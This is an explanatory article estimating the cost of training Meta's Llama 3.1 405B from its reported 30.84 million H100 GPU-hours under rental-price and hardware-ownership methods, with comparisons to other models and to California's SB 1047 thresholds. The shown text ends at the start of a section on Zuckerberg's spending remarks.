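# Training cost estimates for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B

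## What Meta disclosed about the training run

Llama 3.1 405B is a large language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Meta released it on July 23, 2024, alongside two smaller models in the same family. "405B" refers to the model's 405 billion parameters, the values that training adjusts so that the model predicts its training text well. Anyone who accepts Meta's license can download the trained parameters and run the model.

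Training a model this large occupies thousands of specialized chips for months, and "training cost" usually means the cost of using those chips. Meta did not disclose that cost for Llama 3.1 405B, but it reported that training took 30.84 million hours of chip time and described the process in enough detail for outsiders to check that number. Cost estimates range from tens of millions of dollars to $170 million, mainly because the estimators assume different prices per chip-hour.

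### The hours on the model card

Meta reported the chip time in the model card, a fact sheet that developers publish with a model. One card covers the whole Llama 3.1 family. It is in Meta's llama-models repository on GitHub, and the same text appears on download pages such as Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, a technical paper by Meta's Llama Team (2024), describes the hardware, the training text and the interruptions during training.

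In the model card, Meta measures the training run in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor, in this case an Nvidia H100, reserved for one hour. Ten chips for one hour and one chip for ten hours both come to ten GPU-hours.

| Model | H100 GPU-hours | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.46 million | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.0 million | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million | 78% |
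| All three | 39.3 million | |

Notebookcheck's *Meta unveils biggest, smartest, royalty-free Llama 3.1 405B AI*, published three days after the release, gave the family total in the bottom row, 39.3 million hours, as the time for the 405B model alone. Any cost estimate based on that number is 27% too high, whatever the price per hour. The article also put the training text at 16.55 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one), but Meta trained the model on 15.6 trillion in its main training stage. The higher figure is a forecast from the Llama Team's paper. The team had extrapolated from small test models and calculated that a 402-billion-parameter model trained on 16.55 trillion tokens would best suit its computing budget.

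### Checking the hours against the computation

The hours can be tested against the amount of arithmetic that the training required. The unit for this is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A common rule of thumb puts training at six FLOP per parameter per token. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again. For Llama 3.1 405B that gives

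6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which matches the total in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. It is almost 50 times what Meta spent on the largest Llama 2 model.

Next comes what the chips could have done. NVIDIA lists the H100's theoretical peak as 989 trillion operations a second in BF16, the 16-bit number format in which Meta measured its training speed. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so

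989 trillion × 3,600 × 30.84 million GPU-hours ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The computation that the model needed was about 35% of this ceiling. Engineers call this ratio utilization, or MFU (model FLOPs utilization). It is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic. It never gets near 100% in a large run, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. At peak speed, the same training would have taken 10.7 million GPU-hours.

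*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports utilization for three configurations. On 8,192 GPUs, each chip sustained 430 trillion operations a second, a utilization of 43%. On 16,384 GPUs the rate fell to 400 trillion, or 41%, and it fell again to 380 trillion, or 38%, when the model trained on very long passages. The 35% average from the card is a few points below the slowest of these. That is about what we should expect, because Meta's engineers measured the system while it was running, and the card's hours presumably also include time when it was not. The same calculation with the family total of 39.3 million hours gives 27%, which would be hard to reconcile with the engineers' measurements. This is another reason to think that the family total does not belong to the 405B model.

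Spread over 16,384 GPUs, 30.84 million GPU-hours come to about 78 days. The training probably took somewhat longer, because part of it ran on half as many GPUs. The paper also describes a 54-day snapshot of the training, during which the team logged every interruption. Notebookcheck took this for roughly the length of the training, but even without interruptions, 16,384 GPUs each performing 400 trillion operations a second would have completed only about four-fifths of the computation in that time.

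### What fills the gap

At 400 trillion operations per second per GPU, the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have taken 26.4 million GPU-hours. The model card lists about 4.5 million more, roughly a seventh of its total.

Breakdowns may account for some of the GPU hours. The chips in such a run work in lockstep, so one failed GPU can force the whole job to restart from its last saved state. The Llama Team counted 466 interruptions during the 54 days, nearly nine a day. Of these, 47 were for maintenance or deliberate changes and 419 were unexpected. The team traced about 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware faults, most often in the GPUs themselves. Software handled nearly all the recoveries, and only three required significant work by engineers. The team reports that useful training filled more than 90% of the elapsed time, so restarts and maintenance could have used up to a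 tenth of the GPU hours, or about 3.1 million.

The 15.6 trillion tokens do not include the training that lengthened the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Meta did most of the training on passages of up to about 8,000 tokens, then raised the window to 128,000 tokens in six stages, using about 800 billion more tokens. By the rule of six, this adds 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1.4 million GPU-hours at the slower long-passage rate. The real figure must be higher because the rule ignores attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others, and the computation in attention grows with the square of the passage length.

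The pieces add up to 26.4 + 1.4 + 3.1 = 30.9 million GPU-hours, almost exactly the model card's figure. Some of that agreement is luck, because "more than 90%" sets only an upper limit on the lost time and the long-passage estimate is a lower limit.

The method of counting operations also matters. NVIDIA counts 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for one passage of 8,192 tokens, about 9% more than the rule of six gives, probably because its count includes attention. By that count, the main training stage used 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and average utilization was nearly 38%. If Meta's engineers counted the same way when they measured 400 trillion operations a second, the main stage took about 28.7 million GPU-hours, which leaves only about 2 million unexplained.

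Post-training, the later phase that turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, might account for some of the rest. Meta did six rounds of it, each with new human judgments of the model's answers. In each round, it trained the model first on good example answers and then on pairs of better and worse ones. Post-training was probably a small addition, because the example stage ran for 8,500 to 9,000 steps with the largest models, while the main training schedule covered 1.2 million. But steps can differ in size, and Meta also used chip time to generate answers, typically 10 to 30 per prompt, from which a scoring model picked the best.

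Meta does not say whether the 30.84 million GPU hours include post-training. The model card defines the figure as "the total GPU time required for training each model" but lists no stages. It says that fine-tuning, annotation and evaluation ran on Meta's production infrastructure, but not whether the table includes their hours. Meta also does not explain how it treated chips that sat idle during a restart. The European Open Source AI Index, which assesses how open AI models are, lists the training process as not fully documented. The card also gives little explanation of its energy figures. In a Hugging Face discussion, *What is the methodology used to measure the carbon footprint*, a reader pointed out that the link Meta gives for its method leads to a paper that appears to be about Google.

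A normal training run, including the usual lost time, accounts for nearly all of the reported GPU-hours, so the total can't also include a large program of experiments or a long failed attempt. It probably covers the run that produced the released model, and may or may not include post-training. Post-training would account for a few million GPU-hours at most, which affects the cost estimate far less than the choice of price per GPU-hour.

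### Why the disclosure is unusual

Few developers of leading models publish this much. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computation behind AI models, estimates training costs from the type and number of chips, the length of the run and the utilization. Stanford's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) says Llama 3.1 405B was one of the few 2024 models whose training cost Epoch could estimate, at $170 million, and that companies were disclosing less and less about their training. When a developer doesn't report the computation, Epoch has to infer it from hardware and usage or from the model's size and training text. If neither method works, it can use benchmark scores. Both of the better methods work for Llama 3.1 405B, and their results can be checked against each other, as above.

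Without such figures, outsiders' estimates can be far off. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the computation behind his company's models have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. After backslashN (2026) shared the news on the forum LessWrong, in *backslashN's Shortform*, a commenter named Vladimir_Nesov halved an estimate for the Opus 4 models, from about 50,000 H100s' worth of computation to about 25,000. Errors of that size enter a cost estimate before anyone chooses a price for the computation. Laboratories usually keep these numbers secret for competitive reasons, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on the same disclosure by the Chinese news site IT之家.

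Meta disclosed the GPU hours used for training but not the cost, whereas Anthropic gave a rough cost for its Sonnet 3.7 model without the hours. In a note that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, reported hearing from Anthropic that the model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train and used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. An outsider cannot tell what that cost covers. Readers have to calculate a cost from Meta's figure themselves, but they can then see where each dollar in the estimate comes from.

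### Four meanings of "cost"

The dollar cost of the GPU-hours depends on what is counted. A rental-price estimate multiplies the GPU-hours by a cloud provider's hourly price per GPU. The amortized cost is the share of the hardware's value that the run used up, and Epoch AI's estimates add the electricity. The acquisition cost is the full purchase price of the chips, servers and network used for the run, even though the owner keeps them afterwards. The development cost covers the final training run plus experiments, other computation and research staff.

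Each type of cost estimate draws on different parts of what Meta published. A rental-price estimate needs only the 30.84 million GPU-hours and an hourly rate. The amortized cost also uses the hours, and the model card helps with the electricity. At the listed 700 watts per chip, the GPUs would have drawn at most about 21.6 million kilowatt-hours, excluding cooling and the rest of the servers. The acquisition cost depends on the size of the installation rather than the hours. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes servers with eight GPUs each, so 16,384 GPUs means 2,048 servers, plus the network between them and a 240-petabyte storage system. The cluster held about 24,000 GPUs, of which Meta used up to 16,384 for this training, and an estimator has to decide whether to include the rest. For the development cost, Meta's hours cover only the final run, which is one part of the total.

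## Estimates from GPU rental prices

The best-known estimate of the cost of training Llama 3.1 405B is $170 million, from Stanford's AI Index for 2025. Stanford's team and Epoch AI calculated it from cloud rental prices and adjusted it for inflation. Of the 14 models on the same chart, only Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra has a higher estimate, at $192 million. OpenAI's GPT-4 is estimated at $79 million. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on its own cluster, so the $170 million is roughly what a cloud customer would have paid for the same work, not what Meta spent.

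The Index's cost pages give neither GPU-hours nor an hourly price for the model. Dividing $170 million by the 30.84 million GPU-hours on Meta's model card gives about $5.50 per GPU-hour, but this was Epoch's price only if it used those hours. If Epoch mistakenly used the 39.3 million hours for the whole Llama 3.1 family, the price was $4.33. If it calculated the hours from the total training computation and Meta's reported 400 trillion operations per second per GPU, the result would have been about 26.4 million hours and a price of $6.44. The inflation adjustment could change any of these prices by a few percent.

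### How Epoch AI chooses an hourly price

In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) describe the method that Epoch developed for the Index. They collected 90 cloud rental prices from 2015 to 2023. For each AI model, they look for a price that matches the chip and the cloud company that the developer most likely used, such as Microsoft Azure for OpenAI. They then estimate when the developer obtained the chips by subtracting the training time, plus two months for preparation, from the publication date. They use the price closest to that estimated date. If the database has no good match, they use a price from another date or for a similar chip.

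Cloud providers charge less per hour for longer commitments. Epoch uses the three-year price by default, although a training run lasts only months. Its researchers asked several providers for quotes and found that large customers can often negotiate prices well below the public ones. They concluded that the three-year price was on average the closest to what a developer would be offered, even for a shorter rental.

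For Llama 3.1 405B, counting back 78 days of training and two months of preparation from July 23, 2024 gives a date in early March. The implied $5.50 looks like a three-year price at a large cloud company around that time. *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), a price survey by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, updated in October 2026, lists Azure's machine with eight H100s at $12.29 per GPU-hour without a commitment, a price Azure has not changed since December 2023. Azure's discount for a three-year commitment was about 56% in October 2026. If it offered the same discount in early 2024, the three-year price was about $5.40, and Meta's GPU-hours would have cost $167 million. The close match may be a coincidence, but it shows that Epoch's rules could easily have produced $170 million.

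Cottier and colleagues expect rental prices to overstate costs for developers that own their chips or have private rental deals. A cloud provider's price has to cover profit and idle time as well as hardware and electricity. Across the models they studied, estimates from rental prices were about twice as high on average as those based on the cost of owning the hardware. They consider rental prices good for measuring how fast training costs are growing, but less reliable for estimating the cost of an individual model.

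Estimates from rental prices can be too high or too low. Cottier and colleagues checked their method against two models whose costs were partly public. For BLOOM, a model by an international research group, the rental method gave $2 million, compared with about $1.2 million based on the project's budget. For OPT-175B, an earlier model by Meta, the developers recorded 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour for the whole cluster, or $1.98 million. The rental method gave $1.5 million, which was 25% too low.

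### The same hours at other prices

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) assumes a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour to calculate the V3 model's cost. At that price, Llama 3.1 405B would have cost about $62 million, little more than a third of the Index's figure. Epoch AI used a similar price, $1.90 to $2.20 per H100-hour, to estimate the cost of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. At those prices, Llama would have cost $59 million to $68 million.

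There is little public evidence on H100 prices in early 2024, when Meta would have been renting. According to IntuitionLabs, Azure has charged $6.98 an hour for a single H100 without a commitment since March 2024. Prices at Amazon's AWS are less clear. IntuitionLabs gives about $7.50 an hour for mid-2023, but AWS cut its price by 44% in June 2025 and still charged $6.88 in October 2026. Unless AWS raised its price after the cut, it must have charged about $12.30 before it.

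These are all list prices, and a customer renting 16,384 GPUs would probably not have paid them. Most GPU rentals by volume are under privately negotiated contracts of six months or more, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). In March 2026, one-year H100 contracts cost about $2.35 per GPU-hour, and the research firm, which surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers, heard that some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rate they had signed two or three years earlier. Some large customers may therefore have paid a similar rate in early 2024, although the firm does not give the old rates.

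H100 prices have since fallen and risen again. One-year contracts reached a low of $1.70 in October 2025, when providers had spare chips and competed for customers. Demand for AI services then outgrew the supply of new chips, and the price rose almost 40% in five months. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 an index of completed rentals was at $2.74 and the median advertised price was $3.53. The article does not name the indexes, and they cover different providers and periods. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that the H100's rental price rose again in the last week of November.

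| Date | Type of price | Per H100-hour | Cost of Meta's hours | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Azure, eight GPUs, no commitment | $12.29 | $379 million | IntuitionLabs |
| Early 2024 | Azure, one GPU, no commitment | $6.98 | $215 million | IntuitionLabs |
| October 2025 | One-year contract | $1.70 | $52 million | SemiAnalysis |
| March 2026 | One-year contract | $2.35 | $72 million | SemiAnalysis |
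| October 2026 | Completed rentals | $2.74 | $85 million | EconoTimes |
| October 2026 | Median advertised price | $3.53 | $109 million | EconoTimes |
| October 2026 | AWS, eight GPUs, no commitment | $6.88 | $212 million | IntuitionLabs |

Which rental price to use depends on the question. To estimate what Meta would have paid to rent its chips, we need a price from early 2024, ideally from a contract for thousands of GPUs. At late 2026 prices, the same GPU-hours would cost about $85 million to $109 million outside the largest cloud companies. The $2 price is most useful for comparing models, because DeepSeek and Epoch have already used it or a similar price.

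### Llama 2 and the $3 million comparison

The Index puts the training cost of Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in July 2023, at $3 million. On these figures, Meta's costs rose about 57-fold in a year, because Llama 3.1 405B took about 18 times as many GPU-hours and the hourly price was about three times as high. Meta reported about 1.72 million GPU-hours for Llama 2 70B, so the Index's figure implies about $1.75 per GPU-hour, although the rounding of the $3 million makes this imprecise.

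The higher rental price was for a faster chip. Meta trained Llama 2 on Nvidia's A100, which the AI Index lists with a peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second, against 989 trillion for the H100. The H100 is therefore about three times as fast, and the price of a given amount of peak computing power hardly changed between the two estimates. Most of the 57-fold increase comes from the amount of computation, which grew 45- to 50-fold. Lower utilization explains most of the rest. It averaged about 43% for Llama 2 70B, by the same calculation that gives 35% for Llama 3.1 405B.

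The press soon reported the jump from $3 million to $170 million as money Meta had spent. *AI costs drop 280-fold, but harmful incidents rise 56% in last year* (Tom's Hardware, 2025) reported that OpenAI, Meta and Google had on average "spent 28 times as much money" on training their latest flagship model as on the one before, and that Meta's increase was the largest. The article called the cost of xAI's Grok-2 an estimate but did not describe Meta's that way, and it did not mention that the figures came from rental prices.

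The average of 28 seems to come from three pairs of models on the Index's chart. The estimated cost rose about 20-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, about 7-fold from Google's PaLM 2 to Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and 57-fold between Meta's two models. Meta's increase contributes about two-thirds of the average. Google and Meta both trained on their own chips, so an estimate based on rental prices cannot measure what either company spent.

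Stanford does not seem to have updated its $170 million estimate since. The table of contents for the research and development chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists no section on training costs, where the estimate appeared a year earlier. The chapter still includes the estimated carbon emissions from training Llama 3.1 405B, unchanged at 8,930 tons.

### Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3

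Epoch estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train, 2.9 times the Index's figure for Llama 3.1 405B. It also estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, eight times as many as Llama. The cost ratio is much smaller because Epoch priced Grok 4 at about $2 per H100-hour, while the Index's figure for Llama implies $5.50. At the same hourly price, Grok 4 would have cost eight times as much as Llama, or about $1.35 billion at $5.50. A chart that combined the two published estimates would badly understate how quickly training runs were growing.

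The hours for Grok 4 are uncertain because Epoch AI inferred them from vague public statements by xAI. Epoch also calculated the cost from hardware depreciation and electricity, and again got $490 million. At about $2 an hour, renting cost no more than owning, which is another reason to suspect that $5.50 an hour is too high for a company with its own chips.

DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours and cost $5.576 million, or $2 per GPU-hour. At the same price, training Llama would cost $62 million, about 11 times as much. The Index gives DeepSeek's figure, rounded to about $6 million, on the page before its chart with Llama's $170 million. The ratio between those two figures is about 30, almost three times as large, because they are based on different prices.

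DeepSeek's and Meta's GPU-hour totals cover similar work. DeepSeek counted 2.664 million hours for the main training stage, 119,000 for lengthening the context window and 5,000 for post-training. It left out earlier research and experiments, and Meta's total is too small to include much of either. If Meta left out post-training, the comparison slightly understates Llama's cost. The chips are also similar. DeepSeek used the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips.

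Most of the remaining difference comes from the design of the model. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, more than Llama 3.1 405B, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Engineers call this design a mixture of experts, because the model sends each token through a few of its many specialized parts. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of six gives

6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

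Llama 3.1 405B needed between 11 and 12 times as much computation as DeepSeek's model, almost the same as the ratio of their GPU hours. So each chip did about the same amount of useful work per hour in both runs, roughly 330 trillion operations a second for DeepSeek and 340 trillion for Meta. DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which these chips can process up to twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so its utilization was probably lower than Meta's. DeepSeek saved money mainly by training a model that needs less arithmetic per token.

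### A legal threshold in dollars

The choice of price could have had legal consequences in California. In August 2024 the state's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of very large AI models to take safety precautions, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. The bill would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to calculate the cost from the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, whether or not they rented their chips.

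Training Llama 3.1 405B would cost $100 million at $3.24 per GPU-hour. The estimate is well above that at the Index's implied price and well below it at $2. Even with an agreed date, the result can fall on either side of $100 million depending on how "average market price" is measured. In mid-October 2026, the run would have cost $109 million at the median advertised price but $85 million at the price in the index of completed rentals. The date can matter just as much. On the trading platform Ornn, the price of an H100-hour rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to September 7, 2026, as 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* for the Korean news site iNews24. That increase would have raised the cost of Meta's GPU-hours from $83 million to $101 million.

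Llama 3.1 405B would have been exempt at any rental price, because a model had to exceed both thresholds and Meta used only 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well under half the limit of 10²⁶. The cost threshold would rarely have mattered for larger models trained on H100s either. At the efficiency of Meta's run, 10²⁶ operations take about 81 million GPU-hours, which cost more than $100 million at any price above $1.23 per GPU-hour. Even the October 2025 low was higher. The cost threshold would have exempted models only after newer chips or better utilization had made computation considerably cheaper.

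## Estimates from the cost of owning the hardware

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on its own GPUs and still had them afterward, so the run cost Meta the value the GPUs lost during training, plus the electricity. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues note in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024) that a cloud provider's hourly rate is simpler to use because it already includes power and networking. In their longer paper, Cottier and colleagues still recommend estimating from ownership costs for the largest models wherever the data allow it.

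At an assumed purchase price of $44,000 per GPU, this method gives a training cost of about $37 million for Llama 3.1 405B. Other reasonable assumptions give estimates from just under $30 million to about $60 million.

### How the method works

The estimate starts with the purchase price of a GPU, including its share of the server and the network. When only the price of the bare GPU is available, Cottier and colleagues multiply it by 1.64, the average for three earlier Nvidia chips, to cover the rest of the server, including memory, CPUs and the seller's markup. They then multiply by 1.23 to add the network between servers, which they estimate at 19% of the cost of the whole cluster.

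The next step is to work out what the GPU was still worth when training began:

start value = purchase price ÷ 10^(0.14 × years since the chip became available)

The 0.14 is a rate of decline in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year, so a GPU loses about 28% of its value each year. It is based on how quickly newer GPUs improve in performance per dollar, since an old chip loses value when a better one goes on sale, even if it still works. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* gives a similar rate, with the cost of a given level of performance falling by 30% a year.

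The last step is to find how much of the start value the training used up:

hardware cost = start value × (GPU-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

Dividing by 8,760, the number of hours in a year, converts GPU-hours into GPU-years. The last two terms multiply to about 0.32, the yearly rate at which the GPU is losing value when training starts. The formula applies this rate to the GPU's starting value throughout, even though that value falls during training, so it overstates the loss by about 3% over 78 days.

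The method ignores broken GPUs, on the grounds that Nvidia covers defects under warranty. Meta's record of interruptions suggests this is reasonable. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults stopped the training roughly six times a day. Even if each had destroyed one GPU, the 16,384 GPUs would have lasted more than seven years on average.

Electricity has its own formula:

electricity cost = price per kilowatt-hour × rated power × average share of rated power × data center overhead × GPU-hours

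Cottier and colleagues assume that GPU hardware draws 75% of its rated power on average, where rated power includes the rest of the server. They add 10% for cooling and power distribution at the data centers of the largest technology companies.

### The calculation for Llama 3.1 405B

Meta has not said what it paid for its H100s, so the $44,000 is an assumption. We can check it with the method Cottier and colleagues use for their high estimate of the price of Google's TPUs, which Google rents out but does not sell. They take the price of a comparable GPU and adjust it for speed and date. An Nvidia A100 sold for $15,000 in 2020. The H100 is 3.2 times as fast and came out 2.4 years later, during which the price of a given level of performance should have fallen at the usual rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude per year. This gives about $22,200 for a bare H100 and $45,000 after the two markups.

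Meta could have paid less. A cost breakdown of Nvidia's own H100 server implies a server markup of about 1.4 instead of 1.64, which would lower the price to $38,000. Meta may also have negotiated a discount. Each $10,000 added to or cut from the price changes the hardware cost by $7.7 million.

Epoch's rules also supply the dates. The H100 came out in September 2022, and the rules allow 90 days for delivery. Counting back from the model's release, much as for the rental price, puts the start of training in early March 2024, about 1.2 years after the chips became available. The hardware cost is then

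$44,000 ÷ 10^(0.14 × 1.2) ≈ $29,900 per GPU at the start of training

$29,900 × (30.84 million ÷ 8,760) × 0.322 ≈ $34 million.

For the electricity, the 700-watt rating covers only the GPU. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a page on how the group fills gaps in its data, an Nvidia server with eight H100s consumes up to 10.2 kilowatts, 1.82 times as much as the GPUs alone. So

0.7 kW × 1.82 × 0.75 × 1.1 × 30.84 million hours ≈ 32 million kWh,

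which costs $2.6 million at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

The total is about $37 million, or $1.18 per GPU-hour. Electricity makes up only 7% of it, and a higher power price would not raise the total much. For Grok 4, Epoch AI assumed larger overheads and a power price of 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. With those overheads and a price of 20 cents, the electricity for Llama would cost about $8 million.

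### Epoch's own figure

DataHub's copy of Epoch's database has separate fields for a model's training cost in 2023 dollars, its cost at cloud prices and its cost at upfront hardware prices. Dror Poleg's *The price of the frontier* describes the database's cost figures as amortized hardware and electricity. Our World in Data's chart *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems* (2025) uses Epoch's figures and includes Llama 3.1 405B. The chart's description explains the method but doesn't list the dollar amounts.

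Mezha's *Training the Grok 4 AI cost $490 million*, an article on a Ukrainian news site, says Epoch estimated that Grok 4 cost nine times as much as "Llama 3". If this means the 405B model, Epoch's figure for it would be about $54 million. This is weak evidence, because Meta released several models under the Llama 3 name and the comparison might be based on rental prices.

Still, $54 million is plausible as an ownership estimate. The formula takes a third off the GPU's price for the 1.2 years before training, but H100s may not have lost that much value. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, performance per dollar of AI chip spending hardly changed through mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. If a GPU was still worth the full $44,000 in March 2024, the hardware cost rises to $50 million and the total to about $53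 million.

For Grok 4, Epoch AI later estimated how long the GPUs would keep their value and charged the training run for its share of that period. The resulting ownership cost was about $2 per GPU-hour, compared with $1.18 in the calculation above. The difference also suggests that the 2024 formula gives a low estimate for H100s. At the Grok 4 rate, the ownership estimate for Llama would rise to $62 million.

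### The price of the whole cluster

Buying 16,384 GPUs at $44,000 each would cost about $720 million, roughly 20 times the estimated cost of the run. According to the formula, the GPUs had lost 32% of their value before training began. During the 78 days of training, they lost about 7% of the remaining value, or less than 5% of the purchase price. The value left after the run was available for later work.

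The ratio was about the same for GPT-4. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware cost $800 million to buy and that the final training run cost $40 million in amortized hardware and electricity. They consider the purchase price a better measure of the capital needed to enter the field, and the amortized cost a better measure of the economics of training and running models over time.

The purchase price also depends on which GPUs are counted. The entry for Llama 3.1 405B in *Compute-intensive models*, an online table of large AI models, lists 16,384 GPUs. Meta's whole cluster had about 24,000, which would cost $1.06 billion at the same price per GPU. Neither cost includes the 240-petabyte storage system, because the formula covers only chips, servers and networking.

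### Other ways to spread the cost

Companies often use straight-line depreciation, writing off equipment by an equal amount each year. Over five years, a $44,000 GPU would cost $8,800 a year, which puts the hardware cost of Meta's run at $31 million. Epoch's formula gives a cost of about 22% of the purchase price per GPU-year in this case, the same as straight-line depreciation over about four and a half years. The choice of method therefore matters little unless the owner expects the servers to last much longer or shorter than that.

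| Assumption | Hardware cost of the run |
|---|---|
| Epoch's formula, 0.14 a year | $34 million |
| Slower loss of value, 0.10 a year | $27 million |
| Epoch's newer estimate of chip progress, 0.17 a year | $38 million |
| Very fast loss of value, 0.30 a year | $47 million |
| No loss of value before training | $50 million |
| Straight-line over four years | $39 million |
| Straight-line over five years | $31 million |
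| Straight-line over six years | $26 million |
| Epoch's formula, GPUs idle a fifth of the time | $42 million |

All the rows assume $44,000 per GPU and leave out electricity. Tripling the rate from 0.10 to 0.30 raises the cost by only about 70%, because the GPUs then lose a larger share of their value during training but are worth less when it starts. Cottier and colleagues found the same across the models they studied. On average, a rate of 0.10 lowered their estimates by 15%, 0.18 raised them by 10% and 0.30 raised them by 30%.

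The row for idle time matters because the formula counts only the hours the run used. GPUs also lose value while idle, and the owner has to recover that loss from the hours when they are busy. If they are idle a fifth of the time, each busy hour costs a quarter more. The same problem arises with the roughly 7,600 GPUs outside the run. If they had no other work during those months and Meta charged their lost value to Llama, the hardware cost would rise to about $50 million, but Meta probably had other work for them.

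Epoch's method also leaves out financing, buildings, maintenance and data center staff. By the formula, the 16,384 GPUs were worth about $490 million at the start of training, and 78 days of interest at 5% a year would come to about $5 million. Even a company that pays cash gives up the return it could have earned on that money elsewhere. The cost of the buildings is harder to assign to a single run because they outlast several generations of chips.

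### How accurate the estimate is

For models trained on GPUs, Cottier and colleagues give a 90% range of 0.3 to 4 times the estimate. For the $37 million estimate, that is $11 million to nearly $150 million. This range includes the $62 million rental estimate but not the AI Index's $170 million.

The range should be narrower for Llama 3.1 405B because Meta published the GPU-hours. Most of the uncertainty usually comes from the GPU-hours, which outsiders can usually estimate only to within a factor of three, and the price of the GPU, which they can estimate to within a factor of two. If the price is the main remaining source of error, the range shrinks to between about $18 million and $74 million. This range is rough and doesn't include the costs that the method leaves out.

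The ownership method underestimated the cost of both BLOOM and OPT-175B, the two models that Cottier and colleagues also used to check rental prices. For BLOOM it gave $0.8 million to $0.9 million, which was closer to the budget-based figure of $1.2 million than the rental estimate was. Cottier and colleagues inferred the $1.2 million by applying the final run's 37% share of the project's energy use to a €3 million grant.

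The result for OPT-175B is more worrying because it was also a Meta model. The ownership method gave $0.7 million, 65% below the cost in the developers' log. The rental method was much closer. Cottier and colleagues suggest that either the cluster cost more per hour than expected from its GPUs or the log's hourly rate was too high. If the ownership estimate for Llama were too low by the same proportion, the true cost would be about $100 million. One model with an approximate hourly rate is not enough to justify that correction, but the two checks together make a cost well below $37 million look unlikely.

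### GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra

Rental estimates average about twice the ownership ones, but the gap varies a lot from model to model.

| Model | Ownership estimate | Rental estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $40 million | $79 million | 2.0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | $30 million | $192 million | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | $37 million | $170 million | 4.6 |

The ownership figures for GPT-4 and Gemini come from Cottier and colleagues, and the Llama figure comes from the calculation above. The rental figures come from the AI Index.

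Gemini has the largest gap between the rental and ownership estimates because Google designs its own chips, and a cloud customer pays Google's markup on them. Cottier and colleagues estimate that a TPU v4, which Epoch's data list as Gemini's chip type, cost Google about $5,200. This is a compromise between an estimated manufacturing cost of $2,200 and the $12,100 price of a GPU with similar performance. The uncertainty is greater than for GPUs, with a 90% range of 0.2 to 5 times the estimate. If Google's chips cost as much as the equivalent GPU, the hardware part of the $30 million would more than double.

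Meta did not have this advantage because it bought its chips from Nvidia at a price that included Nvidia's profit. Cottier and colleagues estimate that an H100 cluster costs $8,665 per GPU to manufacture, about a fifth of the $44,000 assumed here. We would therefore expect Llama's ratio to be closer to GPT-4's than to Gemini's. A ratio of 2 would give about $73 million, or $2.37 per GPU-hour, which is close to the one-year contract price that SemiAnalysis reported for March 2026. The much larger ratio in the table suggests that the $170 million estimate is based on a higher hourly price than a customer of Meta's size would have paid. But a low ownership estimate could also explain part of the difference. If ownership cost $2 per GPU-hour, the ratio would fall to 2.8.

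## Evidence on spending beyond the final training run

The rental and ownership estimates both price the same 30.84 million GPU-hours. Meta also paid for experiments, smaller models, researchers and training data, but has not published a total. Experiments and other computation probably doubled the GPU-hours, and research staff probably cost tens of millions of dollars. At the ownership price of $1.18 per GPU-hour, the development cost comes to roughly $110 million. The figure is rough because it relies on ratios from older models, mostly from other developers.

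### Zuckerberg's "hundreds of millions of dollars"

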